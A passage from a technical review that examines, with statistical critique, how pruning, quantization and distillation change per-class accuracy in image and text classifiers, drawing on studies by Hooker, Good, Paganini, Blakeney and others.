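| 1 | 2.5 points | 3.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 30 | 0.5 points | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |

Comparisons between demographic groups have the same problem. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that fairness measures varied widely between training runs that were identical except for randomness, while overall performance varied much less. Changing only the order of the training data could raise or lower a group's results with little effect on overall accuracy. A difference in a group's results between one pruned network and one unpruned network could therefore come from data order alone.

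### The Welch test, step by step

Hooker and colleagues accounted for training noise in their test for a single class by comparing the same populations of networks they used to find pruning identified exemplars.

1. Take the 30 unpruned networks and the 30 pruned to a given sparsity, each trained from its own random start.
2. For each network, subtract its overall accuracy from its recall on the class.
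3. Compare the 30 differences from the pruned networks with the 30 from the unpruned ones, using Welch's t-test.
4. Flag the class if the p-value is at most 0.05.

Subtracting overall accuracy means that a class is not flagged merely because the whole network got worse. Welch's test then divides the gap between the two averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{pruned}} - \bar{d}_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{pruned}}/30 + s^2_{\text{ref}}/30}} ,$$

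where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference in a population and $s$ its standard deviation between runs. The test allows the two populations to have different spreads, which is useful if pruning makes training less stable. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if pruning had not changed the class's position relative to overall accuracy.

A flagged class may have improved after pruning, or worsened less than the average class. The number of flagged classes measures how widespread the unevenness is but does not measure its size.

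The paper's null hypothesis is that the ratio of class recall to overall accuracy stays the same after pruning, but its test uses the difference between them. At 30% sparsity this hardly matters, because ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.6%. For a class that started at 95% recall, a constant ratio would then mean a new recall of 89.9%, and a constant difference would mean 90.9%. With 30 runs per population, that one-point gap is close to the smallest difference the test can detect.

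The more serious limitation is that all 60 networks are tested on the same images. Suppose the test set has 100 cats, and every pruned network misses five that every unpruned network gets right, and gets one right that every unpruned network misses. Cat recall falls by 4 points in every run, so if overall accuracy stays the same, Welch's test flags the class with a p-value near zero. But the difference comes from only six images, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.22, which means that a new set of 100 cats might well show no loss. Welch's test can show that pruning changed the results on these images, but training more networks can't show that the change holds for cats in general.

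### Correcting for many classes

A significance threshold of 0.05 flags one unaffected class in 20 on average, so it would flag about 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes even if compression affected none of them. Hooker and colleagues flagged 68 at 30% sparsity.

They also tested networks whose weights they had rounded from 32 bits to 16 after training, and flagged 58 classes. Rounding to 16 bits typically changes a weight by less than one part in 2,000, and it left average accuracy at 76.65%, compared with 76.68% for the reference models. Such a small change is unlikely to have harmed or helped 58 classes. The result is more useful as an estimate of how many flags chance produces, and the count at 30% sparsity is only ten higher. The 16-bit networks also had more pruning identified exemplars than the networks at 30% sparsity (2,019 against 1,819), so many of those images probably changed label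 by chance too.

If the 1,000 tests were independent, the number of false flags would have a standard deviation of about 7, so 58 would be normal and 68 somewhat unusual. But the tests are not independent, because classes that a network confuses gain and lose images together, so the count probably varies more. The evidence for uneven damage at 30% sparsity is therefore weak. At higher sparsities the counts run into the hundreds, far more than chance could explain.

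Mohammadshahi and Ioannou applied the same kind of test to distillation, with five training runs per setting. They compared students distilled at a temperature of 2 with students trained without distillation.

| Dataset | Flagged classes, two teacher–student pairs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 and 4 of 100 | 5 |
| ImageNet | 77 and 83 of 1,000 | 50 |

The number of classes flagged on CIFAR-100 is not evidence that distillation at this temperature affected any class. The number on ImageNet is high enough to suggest that it affected some, although more than half of the flags could be false. The numbers rise at higher temperatures.

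The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 classes and a threshold of 0.05, a class is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.00005. This makes even one false flag unlikely, but it misses many classes with real, moderate changes.

A false discovery correction allows some false flags but limits their share. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $k$ with $0.05 \times k/1000$. It flags every class up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit. On average, no more than about 5% of the flags should then be false. Without a correction, if nearly all classes were unaffected at 30% sparsity, about 50 of the 68 flags (74%) would be false.

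All 68 classes would remain significant after the correction only if the 68th smallest p-value were at most 0.0034. If most of the p-values are just under 0.05, few or none would. The count alone doesn't show how many would remain significant, so a paper that reports affected classes should also give their p-values. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* gives both raw and corrected values for every family of tests.

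Good and colleagues calculate a single intensification slope for each network instead of testing classes one by one, because the results for classes within a network depend on one another, while separately trained networks are independent. They apply a Bonferroni correction only for the five pruning levels, setting each confidence interval at 99% so that all five together have a level of at least 95%. This is a much better test of whether pruning widens the gaps between classes in general, but it cannot identify which classes lost accuracy.

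### Split-half reliability

*Sparse but Not Simpler* measured noise without training 30 networks. Its main model is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with 50 test images per class. The study split each class's images into two halves, calculated the drop in accuracy on each half, and correlated the two sets of drops across classes. A correlation of 1 would mean both halves showed the same pattern of damage, and 0 would mean the pattern on one half did not predict the pattern on the other.

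This split-half reliability was 0.70 at 90% sparsity and 0.49 at 70%. Most of the differences between classes were real at 90%, where the average class lost about 20 points. At 70%, about half of the variation in the measured drops was noise, so ranking classes by measured drop would not reliably identify the ones that had lost the most.

Fine-tuning without pruning produced changes in class accuracy with a standard deviation of 5.3 points and a reliability of 0.54. Pruning to 70% added further changes with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If reliability is the share of variance that is real, the true standard deviation is about 4 points in each case. Someone who compared the pruned model with the original network would have attributed both sets of changes to pruning.

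The two halves contain different images, but the same networks are tested on both. If one round of fine-tuning happened to make the model predict a particular label more often, recall would shift in both halves and the shift would count as reliable. The method therefore detects noise from the choice of images but can miss noise from training, the opposite of Welch's test.

A second comparison partly fills this gap. The study pruned the transformer to 90% using magnitude pruning and, separately, Wanda, which also considers how strongly each weight's input is activated. The two methods damaged largely the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Results from two separately fine-tuned networks are unlikely to match this closely by chance. But the correlation is probably somewhat too high, because both sets of losses are measured against the same fine-tuned model on the same images, so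 any error in that model's class accuracies affects both.

### Controls for a sound comparison

The uncompressed model should go through the same extra training as the compressed one. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, the original transformer was 83.7% accurate. Fine-tuning alone lowered this to 81.6%, and pruning to 70% followed by the same fine-tuning gave 80.4%, so pruning accounts for only 1.2 of the 3.3 points lost.

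When networks are pruned during training, as in the experiments by Hooker and colleagues, the matching control is a second population of unpruned networks, the same as for PIE counts. The number of classes the Welch test flags between the two unpruned populations would also reflect dependence between classes, which the simple estimate of 50 ignores.

Each setting also needs several seeds, and the number of seeds determines the smallest change the test can detect. If a CIFAR-100 class varies by 2.5 points between runs, Welch's test at the 0.05 threshold detects a change of about 1.3 points with 30 runs per setting, but only about 3.6 points or more with five runs. If only one class is affected, a false discovery correction raises these figures to about 2.4 and 9 points. The low CIFAR-100 counts for distillation therefore do not rule out moderate changes in a few classes.

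Some tests cannot reach significance with only a few seeds. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* used three seeds and points out that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the ranks and signs of paired differences, could never give a p-value below 0.25, because two of the eight possible sign combinations are equally extreme. With five pairs, the minimum is still about 0.06. Pairing helps when the pruned networks come from the same trained networks as the reference models, because it removes differences between starting points. Good and colleagues use paired tests to compare pruning levels for this reason.

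Finally, researchers need to select the affected classes on one set of images and measure them on another, as with the weak classes in worst-$k$ accuracy. Jordan's experiment shows how much of the advantage of a selected group can be luck. He split the CIFAR-10 test set in half and picked the quarter of networks that scored best on the first half. On the second half, those networks beat the average by only 0.02 points.

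For the transformer at 70% sparsity, the correlation between halves is 0.49, so a class that loses 15 points more than average on one half should lose only about 7 points more than average on the other. Fresh images are enough to check a particular pruned network before deployment. Testing a claim that a pruning method harms certain classes also requires newly trained networks, because those classes may have stood out due to an accident of training in the original networks, which would affect the results on fresh images too.

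## How removing weights changes accuracy across classes

Most of the evidence on class disparity comes from networks pruned by removing individual weights. Hooker and colleagues pruned ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, while it trained on ImageNet. Removed weights kept receiving updates, so they could return if they proved useful. For comparison, the researchers also tried quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Each row of the table averages 30 networks. A class is flagged if its recall changed differently from overall accuracy according to Welch's test.

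| Version of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Flagged classes (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |

Removing half of the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, but the test flagged shifts in 170 classes, over three times the 50 or so expected by chance. At 70% sparsity, accuracy had fallen by 1.7 points and more than a third of the classes had shifted.

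At 90% sparsity, the test flags almost two thirds of all classes, so Hooker and colleagues' description of the affected classes as a small subset does not fit that level. Some flagged classes gained relative to the average class, but the researchers found that the average loss was far larger than the average gain. They concluded that pruning sacrifices a few classes to keep overall accuracy up.

The conclusion follows if gains and losses were measured relative to overall accuracy. ImageNet has the same number of test images for every class, so these relative changes add up to zero. If the average loss is larger than the average gain, fewer classes must lose than gain. For example, 200 classes could each fall 8 points relative to overall accuracy while the other 800 each rise 2 points. In plain recall, though, losses would tend to exceed gains anyway, because average recall fell by 4.1 points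 at 90% sparsity.

### Quantization at equal accuracy and at equal size

Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization harms classes less unevenly than pruning does. Their main comparison was between the 119 classes flagged for fixed-point quantization and the 637 flagged for pruning to 90% sparsity. But the pruned networks had lost 4.1 points of accuracy, while the quantized ones had lost only 0.2.

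The advantage disappears when accuracy is equal. Fixed-point quantization and 30% pruning both left accuracy at 76.46%, but quantization had 119 flagged classes and pruning had 68. Dynamic-range quantization and 50% pruning had similar accuracy and similar numbers of flagged classes. Across the table, the number of flagged classes depends mostly on how much accuracy the network lost.

Quantization does much better than pruning at a similar size. Storing 32-bit weights in 8 bits makes a network four times smaller. Pruning 70% of the weights leaves 30%, a slightly smaller saving even before counting the space needed to record where the remaining weights are. At that level of pruning, 372 classes were flagged, about three times as many as with either 8-bit method. A developer who needs a network a quarter of the original size has good reason to prefer quantization because it loses less accuracy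 at that size.

### Why CIFAR-10 showed so little

On CIFAR-10, the same researchers pruned a wide ResNet, which has more filters per layer than a standard one. Accuracy fell from 94.53% to 94.14% at 90% sparsity. The test flagged one class of ten at 30% and 50% sparsity, none at 70%, and two at 90%. If the tests were independent, they would flag two or more classes by chance about 9% of the time, so these results are weak evidence of any disparity.

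The test could have detected a moderate shift in per-class recall. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, compared with 50 in ImageNet, so recall varies much less between runs. If the variation was similar to what Jordan measured on the same dataset, 30 networks per setting could reveal a shift of about a quarter of a percentage point. Recall for most classes in the wide ResNet probably changed by less than that. Hooker and colleagues suspect that a tenth of the network's weights was still enough to distinguish ten classes of small images.

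### How much of the loss involves doubtful labels

Participants in the human study judged that 20% of PIEs had inadequate labels and 59% showed several objects, so pruned networks may have lost little useful information. An image can have both problems, so between 59% and 79% of the PIEs had at least one. If the same shares apply to the 5,136 PIEs at 90% sparsity, between about 1,070 and 2,100 of them show a single object with an adequate label.

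That range is probably too low. Participants judged whether the image showed a single object, and many photographs with several objects still have an obvious main subject. Doubtful labels are also common among the other images, though less so. Participants found blur, overlaid text or similar quality flaws equally often in both groups, in 14% of images.

The study's largest difference between PIEs and other images was in how often they required fine distinctions. Participants judged this by whether three labels were close in meaning. In the paper's CIFAR-10 examples, these are the true label, the unpruned networks' most common prediction and the pruned networks' most common prediction. The two predictions differ for every PIE and are identical for every other image. If the ImageNet study used the same three labels, this difference in what participants were shown may explain part of the gap.

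The balance between doubtful and usable images also depends on sparsity. An unpruned network correctly labelled 26% of the PIEs found at 30% sparsity (roughly 480 images) and 40% of those found at 90% (roughly 2,040). This suggests that light pruning mostly changes answers that were already wrong, while heavy pruning affects many more images that the original network classified correctly.

Another experiment by Hooker and colleagues avoids the labelling problem. It uses ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet test images but keeps their labels. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on clean images, but on images with impulse noise, which scatters wrong pixels over the picture, it lowered accuracy from 42.2% to 25.3%. Doubtful labels cannot account for the additional 13 points, because the labels are the same with and without the noise. Pruning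 had removed an ability that helps with difficult images, although this experiment does not break down the loss by class.

### Heavy pruning widens the gaps, light pruning narrows them

Good and colleagues asked whether the classes that lose accuracy relative to others are the ones that already had low accuracy. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture and removed weights at pruning ratios of 2, 4, 10, 20 and 50. A ratio of 2 means that half of the weights remain, so these ratios correspond to sparsities of 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%.

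The standard setting was magnitude pruning of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the researchers changed one factor at a time. They tried ResNets with 20, 32, 44 and 110 layers; three other datasets (CIFAR-100, MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures); and other ways of choosing which weights to remove.

At low pruning ratios, the intensification slope was usually below 1, so pruning had narrowed the existing recall gaps relative to accuracy. The slope was above 1 at high ratios. On CIFAR-10, it rose significantly at every step from a ratio of 4 upwards for all five depths.

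The slope divides by accuracy, so the next table shows the spread of recall without that division. It gives the standard deviation of recall across the ten CIFAR-10 classes in percentage points, calculated from the average variances that Good and colleagues report.

| Network and pruning method | Unpruned | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, magnitude | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
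| ResNet-56, magnitude | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-110, magnitude | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| ResNet-56, random | 6.2 | 38.8 | 36.3 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 47.6 |

With magnitude pruning, the spread in accuracy across classes barely changes up to 75% sparsity and then grows quickly. This growth starts at a higher sparsity in deeper networks, although there is no clear difference between 56 and 110 layers. A simple explanation is that a deeper network keeps more weights at the same sparsity. Higher initial accuracy does not explain the difference, because the 110-layer network started at 88.9% and the 20-layer one at 89.6%.

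The effect was also stronger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but only at heavy pruning. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant at ratios of 20 and 50 (p = 0.001 and 0.025), borderline at 10 (p = 0.059), and not significant at lower ratios. The models for both datasets had the same architecture, so the comparison is fairly direct. Comparisons with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are harder to interpret because the models for those datasets used LeNet-5, a much smaller and older design.

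### Why lost accuracy alone does not widen the gaps

Calculating the slope involves dividing by accuracy, so a fall in accuracy could raise the slope even if every class stayed the same number of points from the average. Random pruning tests this explanation. It removes weights regardless of their size and lowers accuracy far more than magnitude pruning does. If lower accuracy alone were enough to steepen the slope, random pruning should have produced the steepest slopes.

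The slopes after random pruning were negative on average, meaning that classes that had been above average tended to end up below it, and vice versa. A slope above 1 therefore requires the pruned network to keep its old pattern of strong and weak classes while losing accuracy. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, which presumably preserves much of that pattern.

Random pruning is still no fairer. At half sparsity, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 39 points across classes, so the network recognised some classes most of the time and others hardly ever.

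A different simple explanation fits the widening better. Suppose pruning multiplies every class's error rate by the same factor, as in the earlier example in which all mistakes double. The gaps in recall then grow by that factor too. If accuracy changes from $A$ to $A'$, the slope should be

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - A'}{1 - A} \cdot \frac{A}{A'} .$$

Good and colleagues report accuracies and slopes for two newer methods on CIFAR-10. The lottery ticket method removes some weights, resets the remaining weights to earlier values, retrains the network and repeats the process. CHIP removes whole channels.

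| Method and sparsity | Accuracy, before → after | Slope if all error rates change by one factor | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIP, 43% | 88.6% → 93.4% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| CHIP, 70% | 88.6% → 92.0% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| CHIP, 95% | 88.6% → 82.4% | 1.66 | 1.49 |
| Lottery ticket, 74% | 85.5% → 85.9% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Lottery ticket, 93% | 85.5% → 84.1% | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Lottery ticket, 98.8% | 85.5% → 66.9% | 2.92 | 1.91 |

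The measured slopes are always slightly lower than the calculated ones, but stay close to them until the damage becomes extreme. Where accuracy fell, weak classes generally lost more percentage points than strong ones, but their errors grew by a smaller factor. The gap between weak and strong classes therefore widened no more than it would under a loss that counts as even under CEV, although individual classes can still depart from the trend. Someone who depends on a weak class still loses more correct answers, but there is no sign in these results that pruning harms weak classes beyond that.

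The same calculation casts doubt on the benefit of light pruning. CHIP's slope of 0.52 came with a 4.8-point rise in accuracy, and fewer errors in every class would have narrowed the gaps between classes nearly as much. An unpruned network might have improved just as much with the additional training that pruned networks usually receive. Good and colleagues suggest moderate pruning to improve accuracy and balance together, but that advice first needs a comparison with an unpruned network given the same additional training.

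### A regression over 120,906 networks

A regression can simultaneously estimate how several properties of a class relate to its accuracy. In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) trained four architectures on small-image datasets and pruned each network in 20 rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time to reach about 99% sparsity. The experiments used seven pruning methods, including random and structured ones, and produced 120,906 networks and 949,298 class accuracies.

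Paganini then fitted an equation that predicts a class's accuracy after pruning from its accuracy before pruning, the sparsity, the dataset, the architecture and the pruning method. The equation also includes two properties of the class that might make it vulnerable to pruning.

- Imbalance is the class's share of the training images minus the average share. Each additional percentage point went with 1.24 points more accuracy.
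- Entropy measures how varied an image's pixel values are, so a photograph usually has more of it than a pen stroke on a blank background. Each additional bit went with 2.4 points less accuracy.

The equation accounts for 75% of the variation in accuracy. Imbalance has a modest effect. EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, has 62 classes, so the average class has 1.6% of the images. A class with half that share would end up 1 point less accurate than an average class that started with the same accuracy.

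Paganini concludes that rare and complex classes fall further behind as sparsity rises. The equation cannot test this because it has no term that lets the effect of imbalance or entropy change with sparsity. It shows that, averaged over all sparsities, these classes do worse after pruning than would be expected from their initial accuracy.

The equation lets the effect of initial accuracy vary with sparsity, and the effect weakens as sparsity rises. For two classes that start 10 points apart within the same quarter of the initial accuracy range, in a network that has undergone global magnitude pruning and fine-tuning, the equation predicts a gap of 9 or 10 points at 20% sparsity but only 7 or 8 at 90%. This does not contradict Good and colleagues, because the analysis measures gaps in plain percentage points and pools many networks that pruning had nearly destroyed. But it does not support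 the idea that pruning always enlarges existing gaps.

The million observations also contain less information than a million independent ones would. Imbalance and entropy are properties of each class, and the regression covers only about 210 classes, each measured thousands of times. Most of its datasets have equal or nearly equal classes, so the evidence on imbalance comes largely from EMNIST and from SVHN, a set of house-number images. Paganini's very small standard errors therefore overstate how well the result would carry over to other classes.

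In a smaller experiment in the same work, Paganini examined differences within classes using QMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that records who wrote each one. Pruning a small network to about 800 weights lowered its accuracy from 97% to 78% overall, and from 100% to 47.7% for one writer. That is an extreme case, and each writer contributed only 34 to 134 digits, but accuracy consistently fell more for slanted handwriting. An average slant of one unit sideways for every five upwards was associated with a loss of under 2 percentage points before pruning, and of 5 or 6 points in all three groups of writers after pruning. A table of class accuracies can hide these differences because every digit class contains both upright and slanted examples.

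### Later work on other networks and data

The closest recent test on images is *Sparse but Not Simpler*, whose split-half check found that most class differences in a vision transformer at 90% sparsity were real. Sparsity level alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. After two epochs of fine-tuning, the transformer had 81.6% accuracy at 50% sparsity, the same as the unpruned control. At 90% sparsity, magnitude pruning reduced accuracy to 55.2%, a loss of 26 points, while the ResNet-50 that Hooker and colleagues pruned during a full training run lost 4 points.

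Without fine-tuning after pruning, a single class can lose far more accuracy than the average. The transformer recognised 92% of American alligators before pruning and 48% after pruning to 70% sparsity in one step. The study selected this class because it had the largest drop in predicted probability among 100 classes, so the result illustrates the worst case and is weak evidence about a typical class.

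Work on text supports the finding that pruning mostly changes answers on hard examples. *As easy as PIE* (2025) found that both pruned and unpruned language models were less accurate on PIEs than on the data as a whole. The unpruned models' accuracy on PIEs rose as pruning became heavier, as it had on ImageNet. In a collection of Reuters news articles, the most frequent class made up a much smaller share of the PIEs than of all the articles, so the disagreements were mainly in the rarer classes. The pattern was similar but weaker in a second collection, AAPD.

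Which layers lose weights can matter as much as how many weights are removed. Biswas traced most of the damage in his traffic classifier to the first layer, which had only 192 weights. Pruning 80% of the weights in every layer left the first layer with 38, and nearly half of its 64 filters lost all their inputs. The average per-class F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. When Biswas kept all 192 first-layer weights and pruned the other layers as before, the score fell by only 0.013.

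Biswas does not think this overturns the results on images. Large image networks have thousands of weights in the first layer, and the standard version of gradual pruning leaves that layer intact. But his experiment means that a disparity found with one pruning method may not be caused by sparsity itself. Researchers who report accuracy losses by class therefore need to state how much they removed from each layer and check whether the losses persist when they protect the smallest layers.

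## Filter pruning on CIFAR-100, with and without distillation

Developers often remove whole filters instead of single weights because the resulting network runs faster on ordinary hardware. Blakeney and colleagues (2021) provide the main evidence on how filter pruning affects individual classes, and they also tested whether distillation spreads the damage more evenly across classes. Their most detailed results come from a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have few training images, so the effect of pruning is hard to isolate.

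### How the networks were pruned and taught

Blakeney and colleagues used ResNet32x4, a widened 32-layer ResNet. They removed 10% of the filters at first and then more every five epochs (passes through the training images), following Zhu and Gupta's schedule, until the network reached 30%, 45%, 60% or 75% sparsity. They stopped pruning halfway through training and trained the remaining filters for another 120 epochs. They removed the same share of filters from every layer.

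Filter sparsity and weight sparsity are not directly comparable, because removing a filter also removes the kernels in the next layer that act on its output. In a plain stack of convolutional layers, removing 45% of the filters from every layer leaves about 30% of the weights (0.55 × 0.55), which makes the network about as small as one that has lost 70% of its individual weights.

Some networks learned from labels alone during pruning. Others also learned from a teacher, so the pruned network was itself the student. The researchers tried six ways of teaching it, of which three matter most here:

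- Output matching is Hinton's method, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's softened probabilities.
- Attention transfer condenses a layer's feature maps into one map of where in the image the layer responds most strongly, and trains the student to produce the same map.
- Probabilistic transfer turns the similarities that the teacher finds between images into probabilities, and trains the student to find the same images alike.

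On the full dataset, every distilled network was more accurate than the network pruned alone, at every sparsity. The relative changes in the two error rates also tended to vary less from class to class, with less extreme outliers. But higher accuracy did not always come with more even errors. At 75% sparsity, contrastive distillation was nearly half a percentage point more accurate than output matching, but its worst outliers were more extreme.

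### Fifteen classes with fewer images

Real datasets rarely have the same number of images in every class, so Blakeney and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing training images from 15 classes. Five classes kept 50% of their 500 images, five kept 20% and five kept 10%. Blakeney and colleagues chose classes that pruning had barely affected, or had even improved, in earlier runs. They expected pruning to reduce accuracy on these classes once there was less data for them.

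The table gives average recall at 45% sparsity, calculated from the published results for each class. The combined method is attention transfer plus output matching.

| Images kept | Pruning alone: full data → reduced data | Combined method: full data → reduced data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.1% → 50.0% | 88.0% → 75.8% |
| 20% | 86.9% → 72.3% | 87.3% → 82.4% |
| 50% | 84.9% → 76.9% | 86.1% → 82.0% |

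Shrews were among the five classes that kept only 50 training images. The network that was only pruned recognised 76.49% of shrews after training on the full data, but 29.99% after training on the reduced data. With the combined method, recall on the reduced data was 56.24%. (This figure is from the paper's table and matches the 88% relative improvement it reports, but the text gives 54.24%.) Under pruning alone, bicycles lost more than shrews, falling from 84.24% to 33.24%, while apples lost 22 points with the same number of training images, so the number of images alone does not determine how much a class loses.

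The network pruned without distillation predicted the 15 reduced classes too rarely and the others too often, because the reduced classes were underrepresented in its training data. Shrews, for example, made up about 0.1% of the training images after the cuts but 1% of the test images. The network misclassified 504 of the 1,500 test images in the reduced classes, compared with 210 after training on the full data. If it assigned all 294 additional misclassified images to the 85 untouched classes, each of those gained three or four false positives on average, when a typical class has about 20.

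### A gain for the reduced classes, and who paid for it

At 45% sparsity on the reduced data, pruning alone and the combined method had nearly the same accuracy (77.24% and 77.10%), but the combined method had a fifth of the CEV and half the SDE. Because CEV squares each class's distance from the mean change, the typical distance under the combined method was a little less than half that under pruning alone. Blakeney and colleagues use this comparison to argue that accuracy alone is a poor guide to a network's quality.

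But equal accuracy also means that losses on some classes offset the gains on others. Because each class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy and the 15 published recalls determine the average recall of the other 85 classes.

| Method | CEV | SDE | Accuracy | Recall, 15 reduced classes | Recall, other 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning alone | 0.00931 | 0.267 | 77.24% | 66.4% | 79.2% |
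| Probabilistic transfer | 0.00481 | 0.199 | 78.96% | 73.4% | 80.0% |
| Attention transfer | 0.00430 | 0.193 | 78.10% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Output matching | 0.00338 | 0.161 | 78.14% | 76.5% | 78.4% |
| Probabilistic transfer + output matching | 0.00199 | 0.131 | 77.34% | 80.1% | 76.9% |
| Attention transfer + output matching | 0.00187 | 0.132 | 77.10% | 80.1% | 76.6% |

Pruning with attention transfer correctly classified 205 more test images from the reduced classes than pruning alone, and 219 fewer from the rest. All 15 reduced classes improved. The other 85 lost an average of 2.6 points of recall, which is far too much to be chance in an average over that many classes.

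This trade may suit a developer who needs every class to work reasonably well, since pruning alone left shrews at 30% and bicycles at 33%, but a developer whose users mostly encounter the common classes would be worse off. CEV does not help developers choose, because it decreases as the reduced classes recover and barely changes when a small loss is spread over 85 classes.

Probabilistic transfer had the highest accuracy of all the methods. It was also the only one of the five distilled networks in the table that improved on pruning alone in both groups, raising average recall by 7 points in the reduced classes and by nearly 1 point in the others. Its CEV was still more than twice that of either combination in the table, so choosing a network by CEV alone would rule it out.

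Adding output matching can lower CEV while making the network less accurate overall. Flow of solution procedure, another of the tested methods, trains the student to copy how the teacher's features change from layer to layer. Used alone, it reached 78.41% accuracy with a CEV of 0.00638. Adding output matching lowered CEV to 0.00333 but also lowered accuracy to 75.29%. Recall rose by 5.6 points in the reduced classes and dropped by 4.7 in the others. One possible reason is that two copying terms leave the correct labels with too little influence on training.

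### Most of the disparity came from missing images

Blakeney and colleagues conclude that distillation is very effective at mitigating the disparity that pruning causes, even with unequal classes. To test that claim, they would also have needed to train an unpruned network on the reduced data, as the recall for the shrew class shows.

| Network | Full data | A tenth of the shrew images |
|---|---|---|
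| Unpruned | not reported | not reported |
| Pruned alone | 76.49% | 29.99% |
| Pruned with the combined method | 81.24% | 56.24% |

The drop from 76.49% to 29.99% is the effect of removing images from a pruned network's training set. The published results don show how much pruning itself lowered accuracy on shrews. An unpruned network trained on 50 shrew images might also recognise only about 30% of shrews, in which case pruning would have done almost no harm, or it might recognise 50%, in which case pruning would have lowered accuracy by 20 points.

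Distillation raised shrew recall by about 5 points on the full data and by 26 points on the reduced data. Averaged over the 15 classes, the gain was 1 point on the full data and 14 points on the reduced data. The combined method therefore did far more to compensate for missing images than to repair damage from pruning. The researchers had chosen these classes because pruning did them little damage, so there was little to repair.

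The choice of reference model adds to the problem. On the reduced data, the network pruned without distillation missed 66.8% of bicycles. If that was one of the 300% changes that Blakeney and colleagues report, the reference model missed 16.7%, close to the 15.8% that the pruned network missed after training on the full data. An unpruned network trained on only 50 bicycles would be very unlikely to do so well, which would suggest that the reference model was trained on more.

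The CEV also suggests that the reference model was trained on the full data. Suppose that this model recognised each of the 15 classes as well as the network pruned on full data did, and that nothing changed in the other 85. The extra misses caused by the missing images would then give a CEV of about 0.0104, slightly more than the published 0.00931. The missing images alone would therefore produce about the published score, so it can't be read as a measure of the disparity that pruning causes. The same calculation for the combined method gives about 0.0009, roughly half of its published 0.00187, so the rest must come from false positives and changes in the other classes.

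If the teacher also trained on the full data, it had learned from 450 pictures of shrews that the student never saw. It could pass on some of what it learned through other pictures, for example by giving a picture of a mouse a small probability of being a shrew. Hinton's student learned to recognise most threes this way without ever seeing one. *Distilling the Knowledge in Data Pruning* (2025) shows how large the effect can be when the training set shrinks. With a random tenth of CIFAR-100's training images, accuracy was 39.8% without distillation and 56.8% with a teacher trained on the entire dataset.

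A teacher trained on more data is still useful in practice. A company that compresses a network may no longer have all the original training images, for instance because of privacy rules. The experiment gives good evidence that distillation helps rare classes in that situation. But when classes are rare in all the available data, the teacher also learns little about them, and the benefit could be much smaller.

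### When the teacher is also the reference model

If the teacher is the reference model, distillation trains the student to reproduce the same errors that CEV and SDE use as their baseline. A lower CEV would then partly reflect successful copying, even if the errors were no fairer to any class. For example, if the teacher often mistakes girls for women, a student that makes the same mistake would score well.

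Blakeney and colleagues do not identify the teacher. The unpruned network is the obvious candidate, but they could also have used a separately trained network. Copying the teacher could not have produced the higher recall of the reduced classes, because recall is measured only against the true labels. Copying is a more serious concern for the results on the full data, where the main evidence that distillation evens out the damage is that error rates cluster more tightly around those of the reference model.

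In *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression*, Joseph, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020) use the uncompressed network as the teacher and make agreement with it an explicit goal, so that the compressed network keeps whatever fairness its developers had built into the original. Their main compression method, group sparsity, adds a penalty during training that pushes whole groups of weights to zero. The method already used a form of distillation, which they replaced with direct matching of the two networks' pre-softmax scores.

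On CIFAR-100, this reduced the number of test images on which a small ResNet disagreed with its reference model from 1,903 to 465. Copying the reference model more closely also raised accuracy from 66.96% to 68.87%, just above the reference model's 68.83%.

On ImageNet, a compressed ResNet-50 that copied its reference model more closely agreed with it more often but was no more accurate. The next table divides the 50,000 test images by how the two models' predictions differed. Joseph and colleagues report the disagreements, new errors and accuracies, and the number of corrected errors is calculated from those figures.

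| Fine-tuning | Disagreements | New errors | Corrected errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distillation | 4,491 | 1,185 | 1,355 | 76.35% |
| Score matching | 1,890 | 500 | 560 | 76.13% |

Score matching prevented 685 new errors but also prevented 795 corrections, so it classified 110 fewer images correctly. It would still do much better on a measure of distance from the reference model. Someone replacing a network already in use might still want score matching because users would see fewer unexpected changes, but matching the old network's predictions is a different goal from treating classes equally.

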